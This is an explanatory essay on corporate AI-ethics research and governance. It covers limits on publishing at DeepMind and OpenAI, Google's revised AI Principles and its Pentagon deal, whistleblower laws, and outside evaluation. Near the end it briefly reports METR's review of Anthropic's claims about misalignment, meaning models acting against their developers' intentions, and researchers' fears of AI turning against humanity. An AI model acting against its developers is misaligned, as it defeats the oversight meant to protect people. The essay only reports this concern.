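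*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of this field, covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and that companies had made the work more routine, but that staff still often lacked training and organizational support. Most of the evidence is what people told researchers, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so it is an example of in-house ethics research that is somewhat critical of the industry.

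*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, it classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. Such work made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' output than of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release, and the paper concludes that only academics now pay attention to research on ethics and bias, the Ethical AI team's main subject. Just 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses.

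Selective publication would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of it. The universities' figure for the same high-stakes topics was only 6%, even though corporate lawyers were not blocking their papers. Companies may hire fewer people to study these topics, and a count of published papers cannot show whether managers blocked a study or nobody began it.

### Publication limits since 2025

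In 2023 Google merged Google Brain, the Ethical AI team's former home, into its DeepMind laboratory. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes their account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They also said that authors often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind did not release some papers at all.

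Much of this was about competition, and delaying a paper to keep a rival from copying a method doesn't hide a harm. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, which is clear selective publication. It held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, so managers were not suppressing bad news only about Google. Berkowitz reports DeepMind's reply that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the new process told researchers early on what they could publish.

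When Carlini left DeepMind in 2025, he published a post praising his colleagues and immediate managers but saying that DeepMind's leadership had made his research on security and privacy difficult. Readers would not have guessed this from his long list of publications. He said he had managed to write his papers only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say".

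OpenAI has faced similar complaints. In its report on the departure of Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for advanced AI, Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage was not the first person there to have trouble over research they wished to publish. In 2025, four people told Wired that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's possible damage to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports OpenAI's reply that it had only widened the economic research team's scope. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes a farewell message from one of the two who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, who wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm".

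Nearly all of this evidence comes from current and former employees, many of them anonymous, and the companies dispute parts of it. Outsiders have few other ways to learn what a company has blocked, so it matters what employees' contracts allow them to say. In November 2026 the Washington Post revealed that some DeepMind employees in Britain had signed contracts banning them for life from criticizing Google. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google told staff that it did not apply the ban to people who had left, and it has removed the lifetime clause from new contracts. Employees want it removed from existing contracts too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one as telling the Post that even an unenforceable clause serves "to basically intimidate people".

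### Disclosure and independent institutes

In April 2021, editors of the journal *AI and Ethics* proposed that authors disclose who had vetted a paper before submission. This would take little effort and resembles the statements about funding and conflicts of interest that journals already require. Readers of Carlini's paper would have learned that lawyers had reviewed it, but not what the lawyers changed, unless the disclosure included the edits. The rule also would not reveal the 20 blocked studies in the invented example, because a blocked paper never reaches a journal. Medical researchers address that problem by registering drug trials before they begin, so that others can notice when results are missing. A company could register its studies of harm in the same way, or at least publish the number it had blocked each year.

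The other remedy is to do the research outside the companies. In December 2021, a year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and other philanthropies. No technology company can order DAIR's researchers to withdraw a paper, but they still depend on funders and have far less money than the companies they study. According to Patterson and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 chips for about 15 days, or some 3.5 million chip-hours. At a dollar per chip-hour, renting the chips for that one model would have used up almost all of DAIR's starting money.

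Independent researchers can study a finished model, or the text it learned from, for much less than that. Lack of access is harder to overcome. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies hold the logs of users' conversations, the reports of safety incidents and the data used to adjust their models. Universities can sometimes get access through a partnership, but the company then usually has to approve what they publish, so it keeps the veto that independent research was meant to avoid. AI companies also invite outside evaluators to test their models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

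## Whether published AI principles bind a company

Google wrote its AI Principles, decides what they mean and judges whether it has followed them. Many critics concluded from Gebru's and Mitchell's departures that a company in this position can set its principles aside when following them becomes expensive. They were surely right, but Google's later conduct is the best evidence of how often a company does so.

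Some critics accuse Google of ethics washing, which means using ethics teams or principles to look responsible and avoid regulation without changing what the company does. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 against an EU expert group on which he sat, complaining that it had dropped the "red lines" from its guidelines under pressure from industry. Proving ethics washing requires evidence that executives never meant their commitments to constrain them. It is easier to show that executives were sincere but that nobody could hold them, or their successors, to what they wrote. People who rely on a commitment may fare equally badly in either case, but the remedies differ because sincere executives might welcome outside enforcement.

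### The principle at stake in 2020

The four bans in Google's AI principles covered weapons, surveillance and other harmful technologies, so Google did not break them by ordering the "Stochastic Parrots" paper withdrawn. Most of the seven objectives did not apply either. The promise to avoid unfair bias, for example, concerned what AI systems do, not how managers treat staff. Only the passage on scientific excellence, which promised open inquiry and intellectual rigor, was directly relevant to the dispute.

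Both sides can cite that passage. Google can say that it defended rigor by blocking a paper with a large error. Gebru's supporters can answer that anonymous critics who refuse to put their objections in writing are not engaged in open inquiry. VentureBeat reported that Google Walkout for Real Change also complained that the authors had no chance to revise, although the final version was not due for more than a month. Gebru's supporters have the stronger argument, but nobody outside Google had the authority to settle the dispute, and the promise was too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

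### Reactions inside and outside Google

In an open letter, the activists accused Google of "unprecedented research censorship" and demanded a fully public assessment. Within about a week, 1,600 Google employees and more than 2,600 outside supporters had signed it. Employee signatures later reached nearly 2,700, about 2% of the workforce. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to ask about Gebru's exit.

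Some computer scientists began refusing to review Google's papers for conferences. Google relied heavily on this unpaid work because it contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organization. In March 2021, the fairness conference that had just published the disputed paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, a professor at Western University in Canada, declined a $60,000 research grant from the company. Samy Bengio, who had managed both Gebru and Mitchell, resigned in April.

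These protests damaged Google's standing among researchers but cost it little money. Stark's refusal saved the company $60,000. Recruitment was probably the bigger worry, though nobody can count the people who decided not to apply. Many of the protesters objected to the treatment of a Black woman as well as to a broken promise about research, so the size of the protest is a poor measure of how much people had trusted the AI Principles.

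### What Google changed

On February 18, 2021, the day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put its responsible AI researchers under Marian Croak. Reports at the time said she would oversee ten teams. Tulsee Doshi, the new organization's head of product, later put the number at five or six, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light on details*. Google also said it would consider progress on diversity in executives' performance reviews. In May 2021, Croak promised to double the ethics research staff to 200.

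A year later, Google would not give Tech Brew a timeline or any figures for staff or funding. Croak said the teams were still growing. Alex Hanna, who had left the Ethical AI team in February 2022 with the engineer Dylan Baker, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Both had joined Gebru's institute and were not neutral, but Google could have answered them by giving a staff figure.

The reorganization gave the researchers a more senior leader but no power over products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's division, said other parts of Google did not have to ask the division for ethics reviews, and worked with it only if they believed ethics would improve the product. Mitchell had also depended on persuasion. Lemoine still thought Google was "heading in the right direction", and said teams such as YouTube sought reviews.

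### The 2025 revision

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its AI Principles with a version that no longer listed technologies the company would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes Google's reasons as global competition in AI and the need for companies and governments to cooperate on national security.

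Google's principles used to ban technologies whose purpose conflicts with human rights or international law. Google now promises "human oversight" to keep its technology in line with them, along with testing and safeguards. An outsider could at least try to apply the old ban to a particular product, but the new promise depends on how much oversight Google considers appropriate.

Google also changed when it weighs benefits against risks. The 2018 text allowed this for harmful technologies in general, but not for weapons or unlawful surveillance. The 2025 text makes it a general test. Hassabis nevertheless said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Even on the most charitable reading, that Google had always weighed benefits against risks and still did, his statement overlooks the bans, which were meant to exclude some uses from that weighing.

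A company that openly revises a commitment behaves better than one that keeps it on a website and ignores it. Google's employees and the public could see what Google had dropped, but they had no means of stopping the change. The reasons Google gave were also foreseeable in 2018, when China was already competing in AI and the Pentagon was already a customer.

### The Pentagon agreement and Alex Turner's resignation

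In April 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government use.

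The 2018 text might not have ruled out this agreement. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so injuring people is not its "principal purpose". The old ban on surveillance would have been harder to get around, because Google would have needed to know what the military was doing with Gemini. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto and to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI.

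Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures. The protest against Project Maven had drawn far more, when the company was roughly half the size. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened workers' leverage.

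Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, left on June 9. He describes months of lobbying inside the company in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They referred him to junior colleagues and never gave him an answer themselves. Google had not announced the deal internally, so Turner learned of the signing from a group chat late at night.

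Turner directs much of his criticism at Hassabis and Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist. In 2018 both had signed a personal pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that signers who stay should explain how the agreement fits the pledge or admit that they no longer hold it. Dean had publicly backed Anthropic, a rival AI company, in its dispute with the Pentagon. Turner only guesses that Dean never threatened to leave over Google's deal. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Dean was leaving to found a startup. He did not publicly connect his exit with the Pentagon.

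Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. It defended itself more fully in public in October, after Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned. A spokesperson said that Google follows "a consistent process" for reviewing public-sector contracts that includes complying with its AI Principles, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). The spokesperson did not address Turner's central complaint, that Google had signed away its ability to refuse a use.

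### What the principles achieved

The AI Principles have still been useful to Google's employees. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter in 2024 calling on Google to drop its military contracts, arguing that they violated the company's own rules. Employees who cite a published commitment are in a stronger position than those who cite only personal conscience, because managers have to explain why the company's conduct differs from the commitment. Staff had less to cite after the 2025 revision, and DeepMind workers in Britain who sought to unionize in 2026 asked instead for an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Fortune (2026).

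Google has also given up business because of the principles. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the AI Principles. It also said it lacked some required government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive. In 2026 Google reportedly stopped bidding for a military drone contract after an internal ethics review. It also gave up revenue by placing limits on face recognition. Project Maven is a weaker example, because Google gave it up before publishing the principles.

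Such sacrifices are hard to explain if the principles were only ethics washing. They fit better with a company that kept its commitments while the sacrifices were tolerable and relaxed them as military work became more valuable and refusing it became riskier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" terms, the government labeled it a "supply chain risk" and told defense contractors to stop using its products. The refusal shows that a company can keep to a stated limit at great expense, but Anthropic's leaders chose to do so, and no outsider could have forced them to.

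### Whistleblower protection

Outsiders can check a commitment only if someone who knows the facts is free to report them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at developers of the most advanced models if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the act or a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers able to respond. The act defines a catastrophic danger as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

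The act would have done little for Gebru, whose paper dealt with bias, energy use and misleading text. It would probably not help someone in Turner's position either, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

California's act also makes one kind of corporate promise enforceable, though only for extreme risks. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if they fail to follow it. A company can still weaken its framework, as Google weakened the AI Principles, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

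The EU's rules protect a wider group, including contractors and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. Employers cannot use a contract to waive the directive's protections, and whistleblowers may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and DeepMind's headquarters are in London, outside the EU. Neither law protects someone simply for revealing that Google has ignored its AI Principles.

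### Outside evaluation

A company can also invite outsiders to test its statements about itself. Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models act against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

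Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, the same power that Google used against Gebru's paper. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check. An outside reviewer can therefore publish an unwelcome judgment under a veto if the company allows it. Another weakness was that Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and could not look for problems that Anthropic had missed or left out.

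A later evaluation had better terms in one respect. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning in full.

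Evaluation of this kind works best on a factual claim, such as that a risk is low. An evaluator could hardly test a promise to be "socially beneficial". A ban on autonomous weapons is specific enough to audit, but an auditor of Google's Pentagon agreement would need to see how the military uses Gemini on classified networks, which Google itself apparently cannot do.

### Gebru on extinction and self-regulation

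Gebru now distrusts AI companies' warnings about extinction as well as their promises. In Democracy Now!'s interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable ones. She believes they are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She considers claims of a threat to human survival overblown and calls the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

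Her argument is a reason to be suspicious when executives talk about extinction, but it does not show that the danger is unreal, because a company can exploit a true warning as easily as a false one. It also does not easily explain why researchers have given up their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about its dangers. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes a wave of others who have quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Turner puts the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to an EconoTimes headline. He was unemployed when he published his statement, so he had no product to promote.

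Turner does not want companies to regulate themselves either. He concludes from his time at DeepMind that society needs "binding contracts, independent auditors, and review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved", and eventually legislation. Gebru's complaint about liability implies a role for existing courts and laws, which could deal with a faulty product today. They would be less useful against a catastrophe, since a lawsuit normally comes after the harm.
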